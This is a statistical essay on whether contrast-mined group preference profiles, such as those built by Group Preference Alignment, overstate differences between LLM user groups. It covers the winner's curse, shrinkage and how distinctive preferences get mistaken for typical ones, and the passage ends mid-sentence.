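# Do contrast-mined group preference profiles exaggerate real differences between user populations?

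## What a contrast-mined preference profile is and how it is built

Companies that develop large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, mostly offer one model to everybody, but users want different things from it. When a program crashes, a programmer with ten years' experience may want two lines on the likely cause, while a beginner may want the same fix step by step, with the terms explained. Training tends to flatten such differences because developers tune a model on the judgements of human annotators or other models, and the tuned model leans towards whatever most of those judges liked. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, survey attempts to account for these differences. They start by distinguishing the task of finding one broadly acceptable response from that of representing what people want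 and how many of them want it.

A contrast-mined preference profile describes a group of users by the preferences that differ most from those of another group. Developers who want to serve each group better can build these profiles by searching conversation logs or ratings for such preferences. They focus on differences because a preference that every group shares gives them nothing to adjust. The worry is that a search for differences will always find some, and that the profiles will make the groups look further apart than they are.

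### Preferences, gaps and spread

Preference data record what people liked. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses a common format that consists of a prompt, two responses and a mark showing which response the annotator thought better. Conversation logs hold looser evidence, such as a thumbs-up, a thank-you or a complaint. A preference feature is a nameable property of a response, such as step-by-step guidance, that users may like or dislike.

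The group gap is the difference between two groups in how often or how strongly they favour a feature. If 60% of novices and 40% of experts favour step-by-step guidance, the gap is 20 percentage points. When the data record strength of preference, the gap is the difference between the two groups' averages. Researchers often divide this difference by the standard deviation within the groups so that they can compare gaps across features.

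Neither number describes an individual. *Group Preference Optimization* (2023), an earlier method for steering a model towards a group's opinions, treats each group as having a distribution of preferences over possible responses. The width of that distribution is the within-group spread. Suppose two groups have bell-shaped distributions of equal width, and their averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. A random member of the higher group then outscores a random member of the lower one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the averages were equal. Wu and Bodhwani note that variation inside demographic groups can be substantial. They recommend using group labels to define and audit a reference population, and advise against assuming that a label implies a standard viewpoint.

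### How Group Preference Alignment extracts a profile

This report centres on Group Preference Alignment (GPA), a method from researchers at Microsoft Research and the University of Maryland. In *Group Preference Alignment*, Mondal, Stokes and colleagues (2025) set out to replace guesses about what a group wants with evidence from real conversations. They describe the target as "maximally divergent" preferences in the abstract of their first version and drop "maximally" in the abstract of the published one, but the procedure is essentially the same in both.

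Every conversation needs a group label. For comparisons between countries, Mondal and colleagues took the label from location metadata. Logs don't record expertise, so an LLM infers it from the conversation. The prompt allows four answers (novice, intermediate, expert, unknown) and describes a novice as someone who asks basic questions that simple definitions, examples or facts can answer, and an expert as someone who uses specialised terms and asks in-depth questions. The first author inspected 100 random conversations and agreed closely with GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that did much of the study's labelling (0.88 after correcting for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement).

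That check suggests the labels are consistent, but it is weak evidence that the users really were experts, since the human and the model read the same text. The expertise label is also somewhat circular. A user who asks for deeper analysis looks like an expert partly for that reason, and the profile may then list deeper analysis as something experts want. Country labels avoid this circularity because they come from metadata.

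Next, GPT-4o assigns each response a satisfaction label by classifying the user's next message as a sign of satisfaction, dissatisfaction, or neither. The profile excludes turns labeled "neither", so it reflects only turns where users thank, complain or correct. It misses cases where someone gets a poor answer and leaves without replying.

For each labeled turn, an LLM writes a short explanation of what the user was trying to do, what they expected, and why the response pleased or frustrated them. In one of the paper's examples, a user's Python script fails with an error about a missing dictionary key. The assistant explains what the error means, and the user replies that they have already checked and the key is there. The explanation for this turn is that the user wants more detail, beyond the obvious suggestions. The later steps build the profile from these explanations alone, without the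 conversations. Each explanation is a model's interpretation of a person's motives, based on a line or two of text.

Mondal and colleagues then sort the explanations by group and by intent, their word for a combination of subject and task, such as code debugging. Within each intent, they split each group's explanations into minibatches of a fixed size. An LLM receives one minibatch from each group and lists the aspects on which the two differ. It then receives another pair, with the earlier list in its prompt, and revises the list. This repeats for every pairing, so ten minibatches per group require 100 comparisons. Mondal and colleagues mention the cost of these comparisons as a limitation. The repetition also gives the LLM many chances to list a candidate difference.

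In each comparison, the LLM scores every aspect from 1 to 5 (1 for no observed difference, 2 for minor, 3 for moderate, 4 for remarkable and 5 for stark). Mondal and colleagues call this a significance score, but it is unrelated to statistical significance. The prompt neither supplies nor requests counts of how many users wanted what. A 4 means that a language model read two lists of explanations and found them remarkably different. The prompt sensibly instructs the LLM to give the lowest score when either group has no data on an aspect. Less reassuringly, in the published pseudocode, each new score for an aspect overwrites the previous one. The final score therefore comes from the last comparison that rated the aspect, made with the earlier list in view, and is not an average over the batches.

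Aspects that score above a threshold go into the rubric, a written list of features and instructions that a model uses to serve a group. An ablation on ten programming prompts favoured a threshold of 3 or 4. If no aspect clears the threshold, the rubric is empty and GPA leaves responses for that intent unchanged. The paper's example is fixing syntax errors, where novices and experts want the same thing. This check is an advantage over the many tailoring methods that assume groups differ without checking. How well it guards against exaggerated differences depends on how reliably the scoring model gives low scores when groups agree.

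Some of the output looks unsurprising. In programming, experts and novices differ strongly on detail, specificity and error handling, and much less on the use of examples or visual aids. The writing rubrics for users in the United States and China are more striking. In one entry, Western users seek vivid, personal engagement while Eastern users prefer clear and concise communication. Mondal and colleagues had compared only two countries, but the LLM's summary generalised to Western and Eastern users. Another entry lists humorous and creative titles as a difference because Eastern users emphasise playful text more, even though it notes that both groups enjoy such titles.

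### The data and the two uses

Mondal and colleagues drew on two sources: logs from Microsoft Copilot, and WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Their main comparisons had these sizes:

| Comparison | Source | Conversations per group | Origin of the group label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, expert and novice | Copilot | 2,200 expert, 5,800 novice | Inferred from the conversation |
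| Programming, expert and novice | WildChat | 6,000 expert, 2,000 novice | Inferred from the conversation |
| Creative writing, US and China | WildChat | 8,000 US, 800 China | Location metadata |

Holding back a tenth of each dataset for testing leaves about 720 Chinese writing conversations for extraction. These are divided further by intent, and only turns with a satisfaction label are used. There could be far fewer people than conversations if some people used the system often. The first version of the paper also mentions comparing a group with the whole user population when no contrasting group is available.

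The rubrics have two uses. The simpler one, GPA-CT (for context tuning), changes only the prompt. The system classifies the user's group and intent, looks up the matching rubric, and adds its contents to the model's instructions as rules. If the classifier labels the user a novice with a Docker problem, the added rules include "use basic explanations" and "give step-by-step guidance".

GPA-FT, the fine-tuning version, trains a separate model for each group. This training needs pairs of responses to the same request, one better and one worse. Logs rarely contain such pairs, so Mondal and colleagues use an LLM to write the missing response. If the user disliked the logged response, the LLM writes a better one using the rubric for the user's own group, and if the user liked it, the LLM writes a worse one using the other group's rubric. Direct preference optimisation, a standard training method,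 then makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one. In most of the paper's comparisons, an LLM judge preferred the tailored responses to those of the untailored model.

Using the other group's rubric turns a difference into an opposition. Evidence that experts want technical depth more than novices do becomes training data in which novices reject technical depth. If the procedure follows the entry about humorous titles literally, the "worse" response for an American user is one with more playful and whimsical text, although the same entry records that Americans enjoy such text too.

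### Related methods

In the late 1990s, Stephen Bay and Michael Pazzani defined contrast-set mining, a search for combinations of attributes whose frequency differs markedly between groups, such as holders of different degrees in census data. Their algorithm kept a combination only if the difference passed a statistical test and exceeded a minimum size, and it tightened the test as the number of candidates grew. GPA also searches for differences and requires a minimum size, but it uses a language model's rating instead of a statistical test.

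Inverse Constitutional AI works on one dataset at a time. An LLM reads individual choices between two responses and proposes principles that would explain them, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm merges near-duplicates and then tests how well each principle lets an LLM reproduce the original choices. It discards principles that don't help and, by default, those that apply to fewer than 10% of the comparisons. GPA's extraction has no such test against the recorded choices.

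Findeis and colleagues used contrast to study groups in PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people from around the world judged conversations with 21 models. Earlier analysis had found that annotators born in one region ranked the model Mistral-7b unusually high, and that annotators born in another ranked Llama-2-7b unusually low. Findeis and colleagues kept only the comparisons in which each group made its unusual choice, 30 pairs for the first group and 80 for the second. The principles for the first group favoured concise responses, while those for the second often favoured more detail. They had selected the data for difference before extracting any principles, and had too little of it to set some aside for testing. Findeis and colleagues consider this acceptable for explaining a dataset. They also warn that several explanations can fit demographic data, and that people could pick the ones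 that support a prejudice.

Other methods contrast one user with other users. In *Measuring What Makes You Unique*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) present Difference-aware Personalization Learning, which selects representative users for comparison and has an LLM summarise how the target user differs from them. In *Unveiling Inference Scaling for Difference-Aware User Modeling in LLM Personalization*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025) extend this by letting the model choose the dimensions on which to compare people. This widens the set of candidate differences and so increases the chances for a spurious one to appear.

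Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, found a problem with this kind of contrast and tried to correct for it. Their method, C-BPO, trains on a target user's past writing as positive examples and on other people's writing as negative ones. Done naively, this pushes the model away from everything the other people's writing contains, including what the target user likes too. Ma and colleagues call this preference overlap. Their correction replaces the loss on the negative examples with

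$$L_{\text{others}} - \alpha L_{\text{user}},$$

where $L_{\text{others}}$ is the loss from treating other people's data as negative, $L_{\text{user}}$ is the loss from treating the target user's own data as negative, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, stands for how much the preferences overlap. The subtraction removes an estimate of the shared part. (The full objective also rescales the result and stops it falling below zero.) GPA-FT has the same structure at the level of groups, with another group's preferences standing in for dislikes, and no such subtraction. Its rubrics are supposed to leave shared preferences out in the first place, which would make a correction unnecessary if they always did.

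### What an observed gap consists of

Whatever the method, the gap that it observes on a feature $j$ has three parts:

$$\hat{\Delta}_j = \Delta_j + M_j + \varepsilon_j$$

$\Delta_j$ is the real difference in preference between the two populations. $M_j$ is the difference due to measurement or the mix of tasks, which includes everything other than preference that would still separate the groups with unlimited data. $\varepsilon_j$ is sampling error from the particular users and conversations that happened to be in the dataset. The equation is true by definition because $M_j$ and $\varepsilon_j$ together make up the difference between the observed gap and the real one.

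Several steps in GPA can contribute to $M_j$. If people in one country say thank you out of politeness and people in another only when they are pleased, the satisfaction labels will differ even where preferences are the same. The explanations and scores an LLM produces may also reflect assumptions about what Chinese users or novices want. Differences in the mix of tasks can contribute too, even though GPA compares users within an intent, because an intent such as "creative content creation" is broad. One US–China entry describes American users as preferring structured script outlines and Eastern users as wanting imaginative, action-packed continuations of stories. This may be a difference in taste, or it may be that the Americans in the sample were more often writing scripts and the Chinese users adventure stories, and that both groups would have wanted the same thing on the same task.

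Sampling error depends mostly on the smaller group. Suppose that, for one intent, 1,000 American and 100 Chinese conversations have a satisfaction label, and that half of each group favours some feature. The standard error of the observed gap is about 5 percentage points, nearly all of it from the Chinese sample. Collecting another 10,000 American conversations would hardly reduce it.

Suppose a method keeps the features with the largest $\hat{\Delta}_j$. It can't separate the three parts, so it selects on their sum, which is most likely to be large when all three are large and have the same sign. The selected features will therefore tend to have larger real gaps than the candidates as a whole, as the developer wanted, but also larger measurement differences and more sampling error in the same direction.

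A simple model makes this exact. Let the three parts vary independently from feature to feature, each following a normal distribution centred on zero, with variances $\sigma_\Delta^2$, $\sigma_M^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Among features with an observed gap of $g$, the average real gap is

$$E[\Delta_j \mid \hat{\Delta}_j = g] = g \cdot \frac{\sigma_\Delta^2}{\sigma_\Delta^2 + \sigma_M^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

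and the other two parts take their shares of $g$ in the same proportion as their variances. To put illustrative numbers on it, let the standard deviations be 5 points for real gaps, 3 for measurement and 4 for sampling error. The variances are 25, 9 and 16. A feature with an observed gap of 15 points then has, on average, a real gap of 7.5 points, with 2.7 points from measurement and 4.8 from luck. If the developer measured the same feature on a large new sample in the same way, the expected gap would fall to 10.2 points. The luck would be gone, but the measurement difference would still be there, and nothing in the new data would mark it as something other than preference.

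Not every observed gap is necessarily too big. The parts of a gap can be correlated, and some kinds of measurement error, such as random mistakes in the group labels, shrink gaps. If a tenth of the "experts" are really novices and a tenth of the "novices" are experts, a real gap of 20 points shows up as 16. So a contrast-mined profile could in principle understate some differences, most plausibly where the labels are poor and the samples are large. But among the features selected for the profile, errors will more often have widened the gap than narrowed it.

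GPA selects on a score from 1 to 5 rather than on a gap in percentage points. Real differences, artefacts and chance differences in a minibatch can all raise the score, as they can widen a gap, but their contributions are harder to estimate from a score.

### Four meanings of "exaggerate"

People who say such a profile exaggerates could mean several things. Suppose a profile of novice programmers includes the line "wants step-by-step guidance" because 60% of novices favoured such guidance, compared with 40% of experts.

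- The gap may not exist. In the full population, half of each group favours step-by-step guidance, and the 20 points came from sampling error or from the way the data measured preference.
- The gap may exist but be smaller than reported. The true figures are, say, 54% and 46%.
- The gap may be exactly as reported, with the profile presenting it as the character of the whole group. Four novices in ten did not favour step-by-step guidance, and the line in the profile describes them wrongly.
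- The gap may widen when a model acts on the profile. If the line becomes a rule in the prompt, every user labelled a novice gets step-by-step guidance and no expert does. The preferences differ by 20 points and the responses by 100.

The equation covers the cases in which the gap is absent or smaller than reported. The other two cases can occur even when $M_j$ and $\varepsilon_j$ are both zero, so a bigger sample or a better satisfaction classifier would not prevent them.

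Defenders of contrast mining have their best reply to the charge that it presents a true gap as the character of a whole group. They might say that a rubric was never meant to describe the group fully. The underlying model already provides what most people want, so the rubric lists only the adjustments for a particular group. I think this is a fair account of how GPA-CT works, but it requires each adjustment to be in proportion to the gap behind it, and a sentence in a prompt doesn't convey the size of that gap. The reply also doesn't cover cases where people read rubrics as descriptions of users, which Mondal and colleagues encourage by listing interpretability among their design principles.

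Some methods set a minimum frequency for the features a profile may include. *Beyond Individual Personas* (2026) describes a method for writing group personas from clusters of dialogues, using a prompt that forbids claims about any behaviour that appears in fewer than a third of the dialogues provided. GPA's prompts contain no comparable rule, so a feature favoured by 12% of one group and 2% of another could enter its rubric if the scoring model rated the contrast as remarkable. Even a one-third minimum would allow many features that most of the group does not share.

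Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model can respond strongly to a group label while exaggerating differences that the survey responses do not support. A developer who checks only whether responses change with the label would count that as success.

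## How choosing the largest gaps inflates them

Sampling error depends mainly on the number of users, so a developer can work out its usual size in advance. If we ignore measurement error, each observed gap is the real gap plus sampling error. These errors roughly cancel out across all the features the developer examines, but not across those with the largest gaps, which are the ones the developer keeps.

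Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the lot's value. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) describes the same effect whenever people use estimates to choose among options: they are more likely to choose an option when they have overestimated it.

In the simple model with normally distributed gaps, the size of the effect now depends on only two quantities: $\tau$, the standard deviation of the real gaps, and $s$, the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the sampling error. Observed gaps have a variance of $\tau^2 + s^2$. The best prediction of a real gap from an observed one is a straight line through zero, and its slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the observed gap. The noise contributes nothing to the covariance, which is just $\tau^2$,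 so

$$E[\Delta_j \mid \hat{\Delta}_j = g] = g \cdot \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}.$$

The number of candidate features doesn't appear in this formula because a developer who knows that a gap is 12 points, and how real gaps are distributed, learns nothing more from being told that it was the largest of 200. The number of candidates still matters because a longer search turns up a larger $g$. The statistician Philip Dawid discussed puzzles of this kind in a 1994 paper on "selection paradoxes".

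### A search through 200 features

Suppose a developer has 400 independent users in each group and checks 200 features, each of which about half the users favour. The standard error of each gap is $\sqrt{0.25/400 + 0.25/400}$, or about 3.5 percentage points. If the two groups have the same preferences, every observed gap is due to chance, but the largest of the 200 gaps, in either direction, will still average about three standard errors from zero, or 10.5 points. The profile could then include a line such as "novices prefer diagrams" because 55% of novices and 45% of experts in the sample favoured them, even though the two groups don't actually differ.

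The same calculation covers cases in which the groups do differ:

| Users per group | Standard deviation of real gaps ($\tau$) | Standard error ($s$) | Largest observed gap, on average | Expected real gap behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 0 |
| 400 | 2 | 3.5 | 12 | 3 |
| 400 | 8 | 3.5 | 26 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.7 | 6.3 | 5.6 |

(All figures except the numbers of users are in percentage points.)

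With 400 users per group and small real differences, the leading feature looks four times as divisive as it is. With 10,000 users the exaggeration is about an eighth, which few developers would worry about. The third row shows that a small sample does little harm when the groups really are far apart. The severity of the winner's curse depends on how $s$ compares with $\tau$, so the sample size alone isn't enough to judge it.

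The first two rows are similar. A developer who sees a top gap of 11 or 12 points can't easily tell whether the groups differ a little or not at all, because the largest gap varies by a point or more between samples.

The largest chance gap grows slowly as candidate features are added. When the groups don't actually differ, it is about 7.7 points among 20 features and about 13 among 2,000. The number of users has a stronger effect, since quadrupling the users in each group halves every chance gap. Letting a language model propose any number of dimensions therefore causes limited inflation if the sample is large, but in a small sample even a short list of candidates will produce a gap that looks worth reporting. The 200 features here are independent, whereas real ones overlap ("more detail" and "greater depth", for example), which lowers the largest chance gap somewhat.

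### Many conversations from few users

The example assumed 400 independent users, but logs record conversations, and one heavy user can supply dozens. Someone who likes step-by-step guidance in one conversation will probably like it in the next, so the second conversation adds little information about the group.

Survey statisticians have a standard adjustment for this. If each person contributes $m$ conversations and the answers from any two conversations by the same person have a correlation of $r$, then $n$ conversations are worth only

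$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

independent ones. Take 4,000 conversations per group from 100 people, 40 each, with a correlation of 0.5. They are worth about 195 independent conversations. If those 100 people went on talking to the chatbot forever, the figure would never pass 200.

A developer who treats the 4,000 conversations as independent calculates a standard error of 1.1 points and expects the largest chance gap among 200 features to be about 3.3 points. The real standard error is about 5.1 points, so the largest chance gap is about 15 points, which the developer would calculate to be 13 standard errors from zero.

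GPA works with individual labelled turns, so one long, irritable conversation can supply several explanations of what a user wanted. The language model also compares only one minibatch from each group at a time. Suppose each minibatch holds 20 explanations and half of each group wants worked examples. The two batches will differ by 30 percentage points or more by chance in about one pairing in twelve. It is hard to guess how often the model would call such a difference "remarkable". A later pairing may revise the score, but pairing the same batches differently adds no data from new users.

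### Selecting and measuring on the same data

Psychologists who write tests met this problem long before anyone mined chat logs. They tried out a large pool of questions, kept those that best predicted some outcome, and reported how well the resulting test predicted that outcome in the same people. In a short 1950 paper on the practice, "Validity, Reliability, and Baloney", Edward Cureton chose test items using random data. Gelman (2009), in *A longstanding principle in statistics*, reproduces a note from the psychologist Hal Pashler, who summarizes Cureton's question as how to interpret a validity figure that comes from the data used to pick the items.

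Selection can produce a large correlation from chance alone. Suppose 100 people answer 200 questions by tossing a coin. By chance, some answers will correlate slightly with the people's exam grades. If we keep the 20 questions with the most positive correlations and add up the answers, the total will correlate with grades at about 0.6 in those 100 people, which would be high for a real test. In another 100 people, the expected correlation is zero. The chosen questions have an average correlation of only about 0.17, but the total is more strongly correlated because we selected questions whose chance correlations all run in the same direction. A profile made of many mined features can look convincing as a whole for the same reason.

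Real instruments have failed in this way. *Being accurate about accuracy in verbal deception detection* reanalyses data on SCAN, a tool that practitioners use to judge whether written statements are truthful. A classifier fitted to the SCAN scores appeared to distinguish truthful statements from deceptive ones when it was tested on the same statements. When it was tested on each statement after being fitted to all the others, it did no better than chance.

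In a 2009 critique, Pashler, Edward Vul and others objected to brain-imaging studies that searched thousands of small brain regions for the ones most correlated with some trait, then reported the correlation in those regions. *Voodoo Correlations Are Everywhere* extends the criticism to the rest of psychology, on the grounds that researchers also select stimuli, task settings and measures that bring out large effects. Developers of preference profiles make similar choices when they pick a prompt, a threshold or the intents to compare.

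Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the brain correlations were grossly inflated but disputed the cause. In Yarkoni's simulations, most of the inflation came from combining small samples with very strict statistical thresholds. A strict threshold does protect against false findings, but in a small sample only an estimate that chance has greatly enlarged can pass it.

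Gelman and Carlin (2014) call this inflation a Type M, or magnitude, error. They measure it by the exaggeration ratio, the factor by which a statistically significant estimate can be expected to overstate the true effect. A Type S error is a significant estimate with the wrong sign. In one extreme example, a significant result had a 24% chance of having the wrong sign and overstated the effect nearly tenfold on average.

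The developer with 400 users per group is only somewhat better off than that. An observed gap must reach about 7 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. When a feature with a real gap of 2 points reaches that threshold, its observed gap averages 8.5 points, more than four times the real one, and about one time in fifteen it has the wrong sign. If the developer tightens the test to allow for 200 features, the threshold rises to about 13 points, and any feature with a real gap of 2 points that passes is overstated at least sixfold. Contrast-set mining, which tightened its test as the number of candidates grew, would report fewer false differences than a method with no test, but a developer would still need to correct the sizes of the differences it reported.

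Researchers disagree somewhat about how to use these calculations. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, says he doesn't usually use the tools directly because he is reluctant to summarise evidence by statistical significance at all. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, finds this surprising, because the original paper urged researchers to make such calculations both before and after collecting data. The calculations also need a plausible value for the true effect, which Gelman and Carlin call the largest challenge in using them. The arithmetic is not in doubt, but an exaggeration ratio is only as good as the guess about the real gap. A developer with 200 features can do better than guess, because the features together carry information about how large real gaps usually are.

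### Random party labels in Congress

The closest precedent for preference mining is a study of political speech. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, asked whether Republicans and Democrats in the US Congress speak more differently now than they used to. They used the text of speeches from 1873 to 2016, in which 7,732 speakers used 508,352 distinct two-word phrases a total of 287 million times. The phrases correspond to preference features, and the parties are the two groups.

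Their measure of difference is how well a listener could guess a speaker's party from a single phrase. Let $q^R_j$ and $q^D_j$ be the shares of Republican and Democratic speech that phrase $j$ makes up. A listener who starts with no idea of the party, and then hears phrase $j$, should believe that the speaker is a Republican with probability

$$\rho_j = \frac{q^R_j}{q^R_j + q^D_j}.$$

Partisanship is the average probability that the listener gives to the speaker's true party. It is 0.5 if the parties speak alike and 1 if they share no phrases.

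Estimating it by putting the observed shares into the formula fails because most phrases are rare. Suppose members of both parties are equally likely to use a phrase, and it appears three times in the record, from three different speakers. There is a one in four chance that all three belong to the same party, in which case the formula treats the phrase as a perfect sign of that party. With hundreds of thousands of phrases, many will look partisan by chance. Chance also affects the measure twice. If Republicans happen to say a phrase too often in the sample, it looks both more Republican and more frequent among Republicans, and the measure multiplies the two errors together.

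To measure this bias, Gentzkow and colleagues reassigned party labels to speakers at random and ran the estimate again. The labels now meant nothing, so the correct value was one half in every session of Congress, but the naive estimate was far higher. It also rose and fell over the decades, because the bias depends on how much members spoke. The estimate with real labels followed much the same path, so anyone who trusted it would have concluded that speech was much more partisan in the distant past than it is today. Dropping rare phrases left a substantial bias, even when they excluded 99% of phrases.

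Gentzkow and colleagues corrected the estimate in two ways. The leave-out estimator measures how partisan a speaker's phrases are using only other people's speech, so that one person's quirks can't count as evidence about their own party. The other method, which they prefer, fits a model of phrase choice that penalizes every party difference, setting most differences to zero unless the data strongly support them. When party labels were assigned at random, both methods gave estimates close to one half.

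The correction reversed the historical trend. After hearing a one-minute speech, a listener would on average assign a probability of about 54% to the speaker's true party in the 1870s, 57% around 1990, and 73% by 2007–2009. The naive method had therefore produced spurious differences in the early period and missed a real change in the recent one. The corrected figures also show that a difference can remain after the bias is removed. If two groups of chatbot users differ as much as the parties in recent Congresses do, a careful method should still detect the difference.

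The bias arises even when nobody picks out the top features. Gentzkow and colleagues prove that, for any standard measure of distance, the expected distance between two sets of observed shares is larger than the distance between the true ones. In the 200-feature example with no real differences, the average gap, ignoring direction, is still 2.8 points. A developer who adds up all the gaps to measure how much novices and experts differ overall will therefore overstate the difference.

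More sophisticated software doesn't help by itself. Gentzkow and colleagues point to a study of the UK House of Commons by Andrew Peterson and Arthur Spirling, which measured partisanship by how accurately machine-learning algorithms could predict a speaker's party. In a check on fictitious data where speech was unrelated to party, that measure also showed significant partisanship, and the amount changed over time.

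### Pulling the gaps back

Shrinkage pulls a noisy estimate towards a typical value, more strongly when the noise is greater. When the typical gap is zero, multiplying an estimated gap by $\tau^2/(\tau^2+s^2)$ does this, and barely changes precise estimates.

*Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) compares ways to find the words that best separated Democratic from Republican senators in speeches about abortion in 1999–2000. Ranking words by the difference in how often each party used them put "to", "and" and "for" near the top for Democrats and "the" and "of" for Republicans, because the frequencies of common words vary more in absolute terms. Ranking by ratio favored rare words instead. Republicans had 5.4 times the odds of Democrats of using a variant of "baby", which makes sense, but 7.4 times the odds of using "April".

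The usual fixes didn't work well. Removing common function words also removes "her", which is far from neutral in a debate about abortion. Requiring a minimum number of uses puts words that barely meet it at the top of the list.

Their first improvement was to divide each difference by its standard error. If both parties speak about the same amount, the logarithm of the odds ratio for a rare word has a variance of roughly

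$$\frac{1}{y_D} + \frac{1}{y_R},$$

where $y_D$ and $y_R$ are the numbers of times each party used it. A word that one party used 7 times and the other once has the same ratio as a word with 700 and 100 uses, but the first lies 1.8 standard errors from zero and the second 18. This moved words about babies and the details of the procedure up the Republican list, and words about women and their right to choose up the Democratic one.

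They then added shrinkage. One version gives each party some imaginary speech in which words occur at their normal Senate frequency. Suppose this adds 20 uses of a word to each side. Counts of 7 and 1 become 27 and 21, so the ratio falls from 7 to about 1.3. Counts of 700 and 100 become 720 and 120, so the ratio falls only to 6. A stronger version sets most differences to zero. On abortion, it left a short list that included "kill", "baby" and "mother" for Republicans and "women", "decision" and "family" for Democrats. On speeches congratulating sports teams, where nobody would expect the parties to differ, it found only a handful of words with tiny differences. A profile extractor should likewise find differences between groups where they exist and return an almost empty list where they don't.

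Applying this to preference gaps requires only counts of how many users in each group favoured each feature. In the 200-feature example with 400 users per group, the observed gaps have a variance of about 16.5. Sampling error accounts for 12.5 of that, which the developer can calculate from the number of users. The remaining 4 estimates $\tau^2$, so $\tau$ is about 2 points. With 200 independent features, the estimate of $\tau$ would usually fall between 1.5 and 2.5. The developer can then multiply every gap by 4/16.5, which reduces the 12-point gap to about 3. GPA's scores don't allow this, so somebody would first have to collect the counts.

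Shrinking every gap by the same fraction assumes that the real gaps follow a normal distribution, and it can work badly when they don't. If novices and experts agreed on 195 features and differed by 15 points on the other five, it would cut the five real differences to less than half their size. The harsher shrinkage in *Fightin' Words* handles such cases better because it allows for many zeros and a few large values. Tweedie's formula, which Bradley Efron applied to selection bias in 2011, instead corrects each gap using the slope of the distribution of observed gaps at that point. It requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution of real gaps, but it does require enough features to estimate the slope. Even specialists may overcorrect. Gentzkow and colleagues found that their own preferred estimator gave slightly low estimates, possibly because the penalty was too strong.

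In a 2019 working paper, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey derive estimates and confidence intervals that are valid given which option won, without assuming anything about the distribution of real gaps. Suppose the largest observed gap is 12 points and the second largest is 11. The winner could only have won with an observed gap above 11, so the observed 12 is weak evidence of its real size, and the correction may be large. If the second largest is 4, the winner would have won even with a much smaller observed gap, and the estimate needs almost no correction. When they applied their methods to choosing job-training programmes by estimated earnings and neighbourhoods by estimated economic opportunity, the corrections were large enough to matter and the results were still informative.

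With this approach, intervals can become enormous when the top options are nearly tied. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) calls this the exploding interval problem and shows how a hybrid method from Andrews and colleagues solves it. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) points out that the hybrid never quite returns to the ordinary, uncorrected interval, even when one option is clearly ahead. The same paper covers the case in which a researcher keeps the top several options, which is closer to how a profile is built. For a profile with hundreds of candidates and many near-ties, shrinkage will usually be more practical, and interval methods are more useful when a developer wants to defend a particular claim. Neither would be unusual for a software company, since the literature that *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) draws on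 includes corrections for A/B tests, the online controlled experiments such companies use to choose among product changes.

### Whether the order and direction survive

A developer might argue that inflated gaps don't matter because a rubric doesn't include percentage points. The instruction to give novices simpler explanations is the same whether the gap is 12 points or 3. On this view, the profile only has to identify the right features and the direction of each difference.

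When every feature has the same standard error, shrinkage multiplies all the gaps by the same fraction and leaves their order unchanged. The observed ranking is then the best the data can provide.

The best available ranking can still be poor. With 400 users per group and $\tau = 2$, the correlation between observed and real gaps is only about 0.5. If the developer keeps the ten largest of the 200 observed gaps, on average only two of them are among the ten largest real gaps. The ten kept gaps average 9.5 points in the data but 2.3 in reality, while the ten largest real gaps average 4.7. About one of the ten kept gaps is in the wrong direction. With 10,000 users per group, about seven of the ten are among the ten largest real gaps and almost none is reversed. If the groups don't differ at all, the direction of each observed gap is random, however many users there are.

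A reversed feature is especially harmful in GPA-FT because the other group's rubric supplies the examples of what to avoid. If novices want diagrams more than experts do but appear to want them less, the training teaches the novices' model to avoid diagrams.

The order is also less reliable when some features have more data than others, as happens when a developer compares gaps across common and rare intents. Suppose a gap of 12 points comes from about 140 users per group and has a standard error of 6 points, while a gap of 8 points comes from 1,250 users per group and has a standard error of 2. With $\tau = 2$, the first gap shrinks to 1.2 points and the second to 4, so the second overtakes the first, as "April" overtook "baby". The bias can also affect lower ranks, so *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) offers corrected estimates for every position in a league table.

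GPA selects features by a threshold, not by rank, and the threshold reflects a judgement about how large a gap must be to matter. Suppose a developer decides that a gap under 7 points isn't worth acting on. With 400 users per group and $\tau = 2$, about 17 of the 200 features will have a measured gap of at least 7 points, though most likely none has a real gap that large. With no real differences, nine or ten features will still pass the threshold. The rubric should be empty in both cases, but novices and experts will get different treatment on many features where they want nearly the same thing.

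The reply works best for a developer who treats the mined list as candidates to test again on new users. Inflation does little harm in that case, because the second test will estimate each gap afresh, and the gap for a feature that reached the list by luck will tend to shrink.

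## Why distinctive preferences are not typical preferences

Testing the mined features on new users corrects the size of the gaps, but a profile can mislead even when every gap in it is exact. Suppose 12% of all novice programmers and 3% of all experts favour everyday analogies, while 85% of novices and 80% of experts favour code they can run straight away. Contrast mining will rank analogies above runnable code, whether it uses the gap (9 points against 5) or the ratio (4 against 1.06). The novices' profile will include "prefers everyday analogies", although 88% of novices don't favour them, and may leave out runnable code, which most novices do favour.

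A preference is distinctive of a group if it is more common there than in another group, and typical if it is common within the group. A preference for everyday analogies is distinctive of novices without being common among them. Most of the difference disappears for runnable code, which is a typical preference among novices but almost as common in the comparison group.

### How stereotypes exaggerate real differences

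People confuse the distinctive with the typical without any help from software. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, model this confusion using an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who held that an attribute is representative of a group when it is much more frequent there than in some reference group. Bordalo and colleagues measure representativeness by the ratio

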